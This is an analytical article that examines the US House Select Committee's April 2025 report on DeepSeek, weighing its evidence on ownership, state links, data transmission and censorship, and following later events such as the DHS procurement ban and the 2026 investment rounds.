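# "DeepSeek Unmasked": the House China Select Committee's April 2025 report, its evidence and its critics

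## What the report says and where its evidence comes from

*DeepSeek Unmasked* is an investigative report, with about eleven pages of text, on the Chinese artificial-intelligence company DeepSeek. The US House of Representatives' select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee) published it on 16 April 2025. The committee investigates and makes recommendations but cannot send bills to the House floor. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Illinois Democrat who led its minority, released the report together. It calls DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security".

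Liang Wenfeng, who had earlier founded the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. Few people outside the field had heard of it before January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. According to Claims Journal, DeepSeek said that it beat some leading AI companies on certain benchmarks and that training had cost $5.6 million. Technology shares fell, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. CyberScoop pointed out in *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* that the $5.6 million covered only a final training run and left out the much larger expense of getting that far.

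R1 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights (the numbers set by training) and run it on their own machines. A company that does this doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything, but people who use DeepSeek's app or website send what they type to a service that DeepSeek runs on servers in China. The Select Committee's complaint about data applies only to the app and website, but the Committee rarely distinguishes between using them and running the model independently.

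Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models. US export controls require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain advanced chips to China. The Commerce Department introduced the main controls on AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, then designed less powerful chips for Chinese customers to stay within the limits.

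### Four findings, unevenly hedged

The Select Committee states two of its four findings without qualification. It says DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data" to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator that the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. It also says DeepSeek "covertly manipulates" its answers to fit party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The committee is more cautious about the other two findings. It says it is "highly likely" that DeepSeek used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to copy from leading American models. It also says DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered by" advanced Nvidia chips and "reportedly utilizes" tens of thousands of chips that now need an export licence.

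The report does not hedge these claims consistently. On data, the Committee concedes that the extent of transmission to China Mobile "remains unconfirmed", but a few paragraphs later it calls the website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". The heading of the pages on copying refers to "potential" distillation, but a paragraph below it states as fact that DeepSeek staff "infiltrated" American models under aliases. The summary uses the word "unlawful", but the report elsewhere describes a breach of companies' terms of service. Journalists and officials have therefore been able to choose between weaker and stronger versions of the Committee's claims.

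The recommendations come in two groups. The first has ten items, eight of which concern export controls. One of the eight is a whistleblower programme that would protect people who report violations and pay them part of any resulting penalty. The remaining two items are security standards to help American developers guard against distillation and theft, and a ban on buying Chinese AI models with federal money or using them on government devices.

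The second group is about "strategic surprise", the possibility that China reaches a decisive AI capability before Washington notices. The Committee wants the Commerce Department and other agencies to monitor Chinese progress toward highly advanced AI by identifying the researchers, data centers, energy projects and smuggling networks that matter most to it. It also asks for war games, contingency plans, and a more senior, Senate-confirmed head of the Pentagon office that weighs in on export decisions. CyberScoop read this group as preparation for the controls failing. That seems right, though it puts the group slightly at odds with the first, which assumes that tighter controls will work.

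### The forty-three footnotes

Most of what the Committee cites was already public. The table below sorts the report's 43 footnotes by kind of source, and five of them are each counted in two rows. SemiAnalysis, which has its own row, is an industry newsletter by the chip analyst Dylan Patel.

| Kind of source | Notes that cite it |
|---|---|
| News outlets | 19 |
| US laws, rules and official lists | 6 |
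| Companies' own public documents (policies, terms, a technical paper, financial filings) | 6 |
| Chinese laws and official notices | 4 |
| Think tanks and research institutes | 4 |
| Blogs of security and software-testing firms | 3 |
| SemiAnalysis | 3 |
| Documents "on file" with the Committee | 3 |

Nearly all the journalism and analysis the report cites about DeepSeek itself dates from the five weeks between 28 January and 3 March 2025, when R1 was still front-page news and outsiders had had little time to examine it. Some of this evidence is second-hand. For example, the security firm Feroot found the code that links DeepSeek's login page to China Mobile, but the Committee cites press stories about Feroot's work rather than the work itself. The summary also says, based on research by the firm Graphika, that China-affiliated social media accounts promoted R1, but the report has no footnote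 for this research and doesn't return to the claim in its body.

The Committee made four contributions of its own. It obtained Chinese corporate filings, which it used for its account of who owns DeepSeek and for a chart of affiliated companies in an appendix. It received a letter from OpenAI about distillation. The filings and the letter are both "on file", meaning that the Committee holds them but has not published them, so outsiders have only its summary of the filings and one long quotation from the letter. It also met with "U.S. industry leaders" who expressed "high confidence" that distillation had taken place, but it names none of them apart from OpenAI. Finally, it drew a chart of Nvidia's revenue from China and Singapore. This is the only contribution that outsiders can reproduce, because the numbers come from Nvidia's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

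The Committee's own evidence bears on ownership, copying and, through the chart, chips. For user data and censorship, the report documents no tests of its own. It mentions "side-by-side tests" of DeepSeek against American chatbots but gives no note for them, and the picture next to that passage comes from the magazine *Wired*. A congressional report can properly compile other people's work, but the Committee's endorsement adds little to these two findings, which are as reliable as the blog posts, news stories and statutes they cite.

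### Two press releases

The majority and minority staffs each announced the report on 16 April, but they differed on how certain one of its findings was. The Republican announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), says that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". The Democratic one, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), says in the same sentence that it "was likely trained" this way. The report itself says "highly likely", a qualification that the Republican announcement leaves out.

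The majority also quotes Moolenaar, who calls DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal, designed to spy on Americans". The Committee describes what the app collects and where the data goes, but gives no evidence that DeepSeek's makers designed it to spy. It only raises "questions" about why anyone would build the app with so little encryption.

The majority lists six key findings and the minority four. The minority left out "Censorship by Design" and "Corporate Complicity", and the majority's versions of both differ from the report. Under the first, the majority wrote that "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses are manipulated". The report gives the figure as 85%, and only for responses on topics that the Communist Party considers politically sensitive. Under the second, the majority accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of ordering a modified chip to exploit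 loopholes after the restrictions of October 2023, but the report ties that episode to the controls of 2022.

The minority's text is not entirely accurate either. Both releases say DeepSeek sends user data "to the Chinese Communist Party". The report says the data goes to China, over infrastructure connected to a state-owned company, and that Chinese law lets the authorities demand it. Access by the party is an inference from those facts. Both releases also misspell the name of DeepSeek's founder.

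### First reactions

Along with the report, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi sent Nvidia a letter asking for information by 30 April about customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia told the press the same day that it follows "the government's directions to the letter", and that products sold through Singapore go on to other places, "including the United States and Taiwan, not to China", according to Claims Journal. DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to reporters. CyberScoop found OpenAI's part in the affair ironic because OpenAI and other American companies face lawsuits accusing them of training on protected material without permission.

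Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government appears to have answered the report in detail. The closest thing to an official reply came eighteen months later, in response to a US order against using DeepSeek in federal agencies. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposes "overstretching" the concept of national security and would protect the rights of Chinese companies, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). Beijing has also dismissed the wider American claims about distillation. DeepSeek again did not immediately comment.

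### The procurement ban

That order is the closest the government has come to carrying out the Committee's recommendation on procurement. DeepSeek already faced restrictions before the report came out in April 2025. LexBlog recorded that on 11 February Virginia became the third US state to bar it from government devices, after Texas and New York. South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked it the same month. In December 2025 Congress passed a law aimed at DeepSeek's use in the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

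The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dated its order 24 July 2026 and made it public on 19 October. The order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to ask for exceptions. The order does not cover national security systems and places no general ban on private businesses or individuals, The Korea Times noted. Contractors and subcontractors that serve the agencies must comply, Woollacott (2026) reported in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*.

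DHS's reasons for its order resemble the Committee's but are worded more mildly. DHS wrote that prompts "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" and limited its point about account data to copies of the models that DeepSeek hosts. Its footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, an analysis of the iPhone app by the security firm NowSecure, and "a House select committee report", almost certainly *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The Committee had relied on the same privacy policy and NowSecure analysis, so the DHS order is not fully independent confirmation of the 2025 findings. DHS may have had more evidence than it cited. *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) explained that the interagency council that recommended the order can review non-public information.

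The order covers one developer, whereas the Committee had asked for a ban on all models of Chinese origin. Moolenaar's bill to do that, the No Adversarial AI Act, had not become law when the order came out. In *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the order and said that the bill, "if passed", would extend the ban to all AI models from foreign adversaries. The Star reported that another bill, to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, was advancing in Congress in early September.

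### The joint report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee released a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on Chinese open-weight models in general. It is about 50 pages long and has a classified annex. Its evidence is of a different kind from the 2025 report's. Over seven months the committees requested documents from three American companies that use such models: Airbnb, the food delivery firm DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also reviewed the companies' internal evaluations and received classified briefings.

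The committees make five findings. First, Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and much of that use is hard to track. Second, companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and the United States has no open-weight competitor at the same price and performance. Third, much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. Fourth, Beijing deliberately spreads open weights to make other countries dependent. Fifth, the risks grow as the models improve, since their behavior can differ in ways that ordinary testing may miss.

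The concern has shifted considerably since *DeepSeek Unmasked*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on infrastructure in the United States, where one assistant handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. This arrangement does not depend on servers in China, so the 2025 finding about data does not apply to it. The chairmen instead compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. They also point to hacking. The newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, could build complete cyber exploits on its own at about the level of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few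 thousand dollars of computing power can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards.

The joint report makes twelve recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, an inventory of the AI components in software, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The committees also ask the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Private companies could still use the models outside those areas. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects many companies to do so because they put a low initial price ahead of security.

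## Company records and Chinese law: ownership and state links

Liang Wenfeng controlled DeepSeek when *DeepSeek Unmasked* came out in April 2025, and still does. The Select Committee took that finding from corporate filings it has not published, but anyone can check it by searching Chinese company records. The Committee's claims about DeepSeek's links to the Chinese state are much weaker, because they rest mostly on where DeepSeek has its offices, whom Liang studied under and what support the city offers to technology companies.

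### Who owned DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek's operating company is Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research. The Committee wrote that a limited partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en owned 99% of it and that Liang held a majority of Ningbo Cheng'en. Exovera, a research firm, had already compiled the same ownership chain from Chinese-language records. Its *DeepSeek (深度求索)* (2025) reported that Liang held the remaining 1% of the company directly and 50.1% of Ningbo Cheng'en. A second partnership, Ningbo Chengxin Rouzhao, held 49.8% of Ningbo Cheng'en, and a small company held the last 0.1%. Liang shared the second partnership with several others, including two executives of High-Flyer's asset management company.

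Exovera also lists an 84.29% holding in DeepSeek and assigns it to the High-Flyer group, but the figure fits Liang's personal stake much better. The same table gives a share of 68.21% for each of the two smaller holders. If Liang owned that share of each, Liang's total stake in DeepSeek was 1% + 99% × (50.1% + 49.9% × 68.21%), or about 84.3%.

No High-Flyer company was a direct shareholder of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, is therefore imprecise in calling High-Flyer the "parent company". High-Flyer and DeepSeek are sister businesses with the same controlling owner, which is close to how the Committee describes them.

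### High-Flyer's money and chips

The Committee says DeepSeek had "substantial initial funding ($420 million)" through its ties to High-Flyer. That figure comes from a July 2024 article in the *21st Century Business Herald*, a Chinese financial newspaper, whose headline gives 3 billion yuan of High-Flyer's own money as a first instalment. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’*, which the Committee also cites, draws on the same article but says only that the investment "may have totaled" that much. In January 2025, the company records showed only 10 million yuan of registered capital, about $1.4 million.

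The Committee's footnote mistranslates the newspaper's headline as "Quantitative Trading Giant Ubiquant Disrupts AI Large Model Space". The Chinese name in the headline, 幻方 (Huanfang), is High-Flyer's. Ubiquant is a competing fund, called 九坤 (Jiukun) in Chinese. The error doesn't affect the finding, but anyone who relied on the English title would attribute the money to the wrong company.

Firefly, the computing cluster that High-Flyer built for AI research, has 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. This claim is well supported because the Committee cites the companies' own 2024 technical paper, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*. The Jamestown Foundation noted that High-Flyer had put more than 1 billion yuan into two Firefly clusters by 2021, a year before the US controls on such chips began. DeepSeek therefore started with a large cluster that a private hedge fund had paid for.

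### The investors of 2026

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the company then raised about 50 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. Liang led the round, although there had been speculation that China's state chip fund would. A second round that autumn raised about 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

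The company registry recorded the latest shareholders on 17 November. The table sets Exovera's figures beside those in 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

| Shareholder | January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 99% | 49.7% |
| Liang Wenfeng, directly | 1% | 25.6% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (second-round investors) | – | 17.3% |
| Hangzhou Chengli (first-round investors) | – | 7.0% |
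| National AI Industry Investment Fund (state) | – | 0.4% |

Liang now holds about 67.4% of DeepSeek directly and indirectly, according to an estimate in IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), but he controls a larger share of the votes. Nearly all the outside money went into the two Hangzhou partnerships. The general partner makes the decisions in a limited partnership, and in both of these the general partner is a company 99% owned by Liang (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*). The investors in the partnerships have no votes, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The state AI fund, however, holds its 0.4% directly. If Liang still controls Ningbo Cheng'en, he decides how more than 99% of the shares are voted.

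State-owned investors have nonetheless become a large source of money. According to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, whose figures 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relayed in Chinese, state investors supplied 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first, and about 19% of the two together. At the second round's valuation, that money bought roughly 5% of the company.

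China Mobile is one of these investors. Its investment arm contributed 7.65% of the second-round partnership, which amounts to about 1.3% of DeepSeek. In 2025 the Committee emphasized China Mobile because of code in DeepSeek's login page, and the two companies now also have a documented financial tie. Tencent, another company on the Defense Department's January 2025 list of Chinese military companies, invested in both rounds.

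杨 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that DeepSeek gave these investors little information and almost no room to negotiate the terms. One state investor stayed out because its own rules forbid investing through such structures.

The 2026 investments are stronger evidence of a state link than anything in the 2025 report. The Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee say in their joint November 2026 report that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with support from state funds and state-owned shareholders. The filings confirm that DeepSeek has state-owned shareholders, but they do not show state control. An investor without voting rights can still have influence if the company expects to need more money. DeepSeek has also hired Citic Securities, a state-backed broker that invested in the second round, to prepare a stock market listing in Shanghai, according to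 郑. Outsiders would learn much more about these arrangements from a prospectus.

### The state links alleged in 2025

The Committee first notes that DeepSeek operates within Hangzhou's Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor, a subsidised development zone that it describes as "explicitly guided by 'Xi Jinping Thought'". The footnote cites Hangzhou's December 2021 plan for its AI industry, which predates DeepSeek. According to Brazil, the plan calls for the city to cultivate private AI companies, guided by the spirit of Xi's doctrine. Chinese official plans routinely include such language. The Republican press release then applied the phrase to DeepSeek's owner, which it called "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought" and "led by Lian Wenfang", without evidence about the company's own views.

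Subsidies are available to companies like DeepSeek, but it is not known to have received any. Hangzhou offers model developers up to 250 million yuan a year in computing vouchers, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise*. The science ministry also named a High-Flyer affiliate a "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and 2023, which made it eligible for tax breaks and other support. But the Jamestown Foundation found that 13,191 companies in Zhejiang province received that status in 2023. Neither source shows what support DeepSeek or High-Flyer received.

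The Committee also draws a link through Xiang Zhiyu. It states as fact that Xiang taught Liang, and says that some of Xiang's work has military uses, such as "drone swarms and battlefield systems". Its source, Brazil, says only that Liang "appears" to have first studied AI under Xiang at Zhejiang University. In 2011 the two published a paper on tracking targets with a camera. Xiang has written about drone swarms and about vehicles that must navigate battlefields without GPS, but most of Xiang's work is for civilian uses such as recognising traffic lights and pedestrians. The Committee leaves out this civilian work. A joint paper from twelve years before DeepSeek's founding is also very weak evidence about the company. Yet the day after the Committee's report came out, the news agency PTI reported in *US House Committee brands China's DeepSeek 'profound threat'* that the Committee had found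 "ties to military research".

The Committee also alleges that DeepSeek has ties to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute organised by the provincial government, Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba. It says the science ministry called the Lab the "core soul" of building "national strategic scientific and technological capabilities". The Committee merged two statements that Brazil reports separately. In 2017 the ministry called the Lab the core soul of building the Hangzhou corridor, and the Lab describes its own aim as building national strategic capabilities. The merged version makes the Lab sound more important to Beijing than the ministry's words did. Brazil shows that DeepSeek and the Lab belong to the same regional AI scene, but documents no joint project, contract or shared staff.

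The Committee's footnote for this passage cites the Jamestown Foundation article on predicting the next DeepSeek, but that article mentions neither Zhejiang Lab nor the "state-linked hardware distributors" that the report names in the same sentence. The only sign of a distributor in the Committee's notes is a post on Xueqiu, an investors' forum. The post's title connects DeepSeek's Firefly cluster with a "Firefly Factory" at 中电港 (CECport), a distributor in the state-owned China Electronics group, but the cluster and the factory may have only the name in common.

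The Jamestown Foundation had stronger material that the Committee did not use. DeepSeek's Beijing subsidiary was one of thirty main drafters of a national data security standard in 2023. In January 2025 Liang attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang consulted outside experts. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) highlighted this meeting. Officials evidently knew and valued the company, but this does not show that they directed it. The Foundation also looked at online rumours that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was behind DeepSeek and found no evidence for them.

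### What Chinese law allows

The Committee cites four statutes that it says "compel companies to share data with state authorities". These laws apply to companies throughout China, so the Committee's legal argument doesn't depend on any of the links above. The broadest is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work and keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help.

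The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when those agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations, subject to internal government approval. The Personal Information Protection Law fits the Committee's description less well because it mainly restricts what companies may do with personal data, though it allows officials to handle such data to carry out their legal duties. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, also reads Chinese law as requiring private companies to cooperate.

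The authorities could therefore demand the user data that DeepSeek holds in China. The Committee cites no case in which they did, but the lack of a known case is not very reassuring, since a company would have to keep such a demand secret. A government agency can reasonably keep sensitive material out of the app because the authorities have this power, but accusing DeepSeek of actual spying requires evidence that they have used it.

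On 17 April 2025, the day after the report came out, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the Chinese government had never asked any company to "collect or store data against laws" and never would (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on April 17, 2025*, 2025). Lin was answering a question about Chinese-made drones in Britain. Beijing's standing denial doesn't rule out requests that Chinese law authorises, which are the ones that worry the Committee. On DeepSeek itself, PTI reported that China objected to other governments' restrictions as politicising trade and technology, an objection that doesn't address who can see the data.

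The main censorship rule is a set of interim measures on generative AI services that Chinese regulators issued in July 2023. They require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion. Companies must comply without waiting for an official to ask, so the difference between what the state can demand and what it has demanded matters less here. But the measures cover only services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, a limit the Committee does not mention. DeepSeek may give Americans the same answers because running one model for everyone is simpler. The measures do not require it to, so the Committee's phrase "as required by Chinese law" is too broad when applied to American users.

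The Committee also interprets Chinese rules on algorithm "controllability" as letting the authorities modify how an AI system behaves. Its footnotes cite trial measures on the ethical review of research, which list controllability alongside principles such as fairness and transparency.

### The claim of military support

In June 2025, two months after the Committee's report, Reuters published a more serious accusation by an unnamed senior State Department official, who said DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said this support went beyond making open-weight models available. According to the official, DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and related organisations, and it shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. Evidence of such sharing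 would fill the gap in the Committee's legal argument, but the official made none public. Reuters could not verify the procurement data, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

Procurement records are ambiguous evidence. Anyone can download R1's weights, so a military unit that wants a computer able to run the model may name DeepSeek in its tender even if DeepSeek has no part in the sale. A contract with DeepSeek itself, or work by its staff for a military institute, would be much stronger evidence.

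DeepSeek was not on the Defense Department's January 2025 list of Chinese military companies, which the Committee cited in discussing China Mobile and Tencent. It is uncertain whether the department has added DeepSeek since.

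## Software tests: where user data goes and what the model refuses to say

The best evidence of where DeepSeek's user data goes is the company's own privacy policy, which says that it stores data on servers in China. The Select Committee acknowledges that DeepSeek sends the data there "by its own admission", but its summary says the company "funnels" Americans' data to China, which makes a publicly disclosed practice sound secret. Storage in China matters because Chinese law lets the authorities demand the data. The security firms' tests address the further claims that a state-owned telecoms operator handles some of the data and that the app protects it badly.

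### The China Mobile code

Feroot Security, a Canadian firm that looks for threats on websites, examined the script that runs when someone logs in to DeepSeek's website. The script was heavily obfuscated, or scrambled to make it hard to read. Feroot deciphered it and found that it appeared to collect detailed information about the user's device. Unusually, it also contained links to China Mobile's systems for authentication and identity management. *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) report on the finding, notes that technology companies everywhere collect such device "fingerprints" for security, verification and advertising.

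The AP asked two academic security experts, Serge Egelman of Berkeley and Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary, to check Feroot's work, and both confirmed the links. None of the testers saw any data reach China Mobile when they logged in from North America, though they could not rule out that it did for some users. Reardon thought the code probably became active for certain users or login methods. A mobile operator's identity service would most naturally check people who sign up with that operator's phone numbers, which would explain why testers in North America saw nothing. This is a guess, because neither DeepSeek nor China Mobile answered the AP's questions. Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, found it "hard to believe that something like this was accidental". He is probably right, but the link could still have an ordinary purpose, such as this kind of identity check.

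The Select Committee concedes that the extent of transmission "remains unconfirmed", but even this overstates the evidence, because it implies that someone has confirmed at least some transmission. Elsewhere the Committee says without qualification that DeepSeek, by relying on China Mobile, "ensures that Americans' data is stored and transmitted" through networks the Chinese government controls, but no tester found that. According to Tau, the code could send "some user login information", much less than the chat histories that the Committee lists among the data DeepSeek collects. The tests covered only the website, not the mobile app, which was then among the most downloaded in Apple's and Google's stores.

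### The iPhone app

NowSecure, a firm whose analysis the Department of Homeland Security later cited, examined DeepSeek's iPhone app and on 6 February 2025 reported "multiple security and privacy flaws". The Select Committee cites this work when it says that DeepSeek collects chat histories, device details and "even the way a person types". On encryption, the Committee cites a news story from the website BGR, whose headline says that the mobile apps send sensitive data to China with no encryption. The Committee says more cautiously that DeepSeek sends "much of its data without meaningful security measures".

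Poor encryption is a security defect, because anyone who can monitor the network between a phone and the server may be able to read the data. But it is weak evidence of spying. DeepSeek receives the data anyway, and the Chinese authorities can demand it from the company, so poor encryption mostly helps other eavesdroppers. Carelessness explains the flaw at least as well as the malicious intent the Committee hints at.

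The Committee also says DeepSeek "integrates tracking tools" from the Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent. The report's notes for that passage cover the legal status of ByteDance and Tencent in the United States, ByteDance's surveillance of journalists and Baidu's role in Chinese censorship. None cites a test that found these companies' tools in DeepSeek's software. The claim may be correct, but readers can't check it from those notes.

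The Committee says the evidence on data and censorship "prompted multiple countries to impose restrictions on the app", citing a TechCrunch list dated 3 February 2025. The AP published Feroot's finding on 5 February and NowSecure published on 6 February, so neither test could have prompted restrictions that were already in place on 3 February.

### American companies and American hosts

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told a House science subcommittee hearing on 8 April that American AI models "also ingest all of our data" and that their makers don't say how they use it. Stoyanovich argued that the United States should therefore start with its own companies before it claims the moral high ground. The hearing took place eight days before the Committee published its report, but Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*,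 quotes the objection next to the Committee's findings, so it reads like a reply to them.

The objection doesn't address the Committee's main worry, that a rival government could obtain the data. Former National Security Agency official Stewart Baker told the AP that what people type into a chatbot is likely to matter more to national security than anything they do on TikTok. Stoyanovich's argument is stronger when applied to remedies, because banning one Chinese app leaves Americans' data just as exposed everywhere else. In *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich* (2025), she recommended robust data protection rules to safeguard national security as well as privacy.

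The findings about data don't apply to someone who runs R1 on their own machine, because the privacy policy, the login script and the iPhone app all belong to DeepSeek's own service. Stoyanovich noted that R1 and V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek released a month before R1, were also available on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where prompts go to Microsoft. But a developer can train censorship into a model's weights, in which case it remains even when someone else runs the model.

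### Where the 85% came from

The Select Committee writes that DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses its responses on topics the Communist Party considers sensitive "in 85% of cases". The number comes from *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, a blog post of 28 January 2025 by Webster, the chief executive of Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models. Webster started with some questions on subjects the party was likely to censor, such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping, and generated more by machine, for a total of 1,360 prompts, about 20 for each topic. Webster put them to R1 through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many developers' models.

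Webster noticed that R1 skipped its usual reasoning when it gave a canned political reply, so the test counted any answer without reasoning as censored. R1 censored 1,156 of the 1,360 prompts (85%) by this measure. Webster said the remaining prompts were generally "not China-specific enough". The rate would have been close to 100% without those prompts, and lower with more of them. Promptfoo chose the prompts because they were likely to trigger censorship, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

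Later accounts, starting with the majority's press release, left out these limits. The Washington Times (2025) attributed the figure to the Committee's own investigators, and Taipei Times (2025) presented it as a maximum.

| Source | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| Webster | "About 85%" of Promptfoo's 1,360 prompts |
| Select Committee, report | 85% of the chatbot's responses on politically sensitive topics |
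| Select Committee, majority press release | "More than 85%" of DeepSeek's responses |
| The Washington Times | 85% of the app's responses to queries |
| Taipei Times | "Up to 85 percent" of responses |

Promptfoo's test did not use the app at all.

American models also refuse many of Promptfoo's prompts, such as one asking how to get around local media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) examined a public set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive to the party, almost certainly the ones that R1 had censored for Promptfoo. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them, and the researchers judged a large share to be harmful in themselves. If the two sets are the same, only about 200 of Promptfoo's original 1,360 prompts (14%) were censored by R1 but answered by the OpenAI model.

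That comparison is too favorable to R1, because R1 answered the Taipei prompt with a long statement that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification is inevitable. A safety rule might justify refusing the request, but it would not require that statement.

The Committee calls the censorship "a calculated effort to expand the PRC's control over global information". Webster, whose data the Committee uses, described the censorship as crude and suggested that DeepSeek had done "the bare minimum necessary to satisfy CCP controls". Webster presented this as speculation, and the Committee offers no evidence about DeepSeek's motives either. Naseh and colleagues later tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and released, and found that each censored at most 0.3% of a large set of prompts that R1 censored. This supports Webster's view, because the smaller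 models are the easiest to run and a company that wanted to spread censorship abroad would be unlikely to leave it out of them.

### Why other tests give other numbers

Measured censorship rates depend heavily on how researchers choose their questions. Naseh and colleagues wanted to separate "local censorship", which is peculiar to one model, from the refusals of dangerous requests that all major models share. They took their topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, maintained by the independent news organisation China Digital Times. They then collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and an AI model, removed any that one of three American models flagged as harmful, and kept only those that R1 censored. That left about 10,030 prompts. Because R1 censors all of them by design, the set is useful only for comparisons. V3 censored about 13% of the same prompts, which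 probably understates its censorship, since the researchers didn't look for prompts that V3 in particular would refuse.

A second experiment in the same paper is better evidence for the Committee. The researchers generated 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories, without first checking how R1 would respond. R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories and more than 90% of them in 86. It censored two-thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, the least censored category. The 85% figure may therefore be too low for R1 on topics that Chinese censors already target.

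Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used the same archive and got a far lower figure. They used DeepSeek's own API, which lets programmers use the model on the company's servers, to ask R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics. Twelve topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank. For another 72 (11.1%), the topic's keywords appeared in R1's reasoning but not in its answer. Twenty topics unrelated to China produced neither result. The 72 answers fit the Committee's word "covertly" better than Promptfoo's canned replies do, because someone who read only the final answer would not know what R1 had left out.

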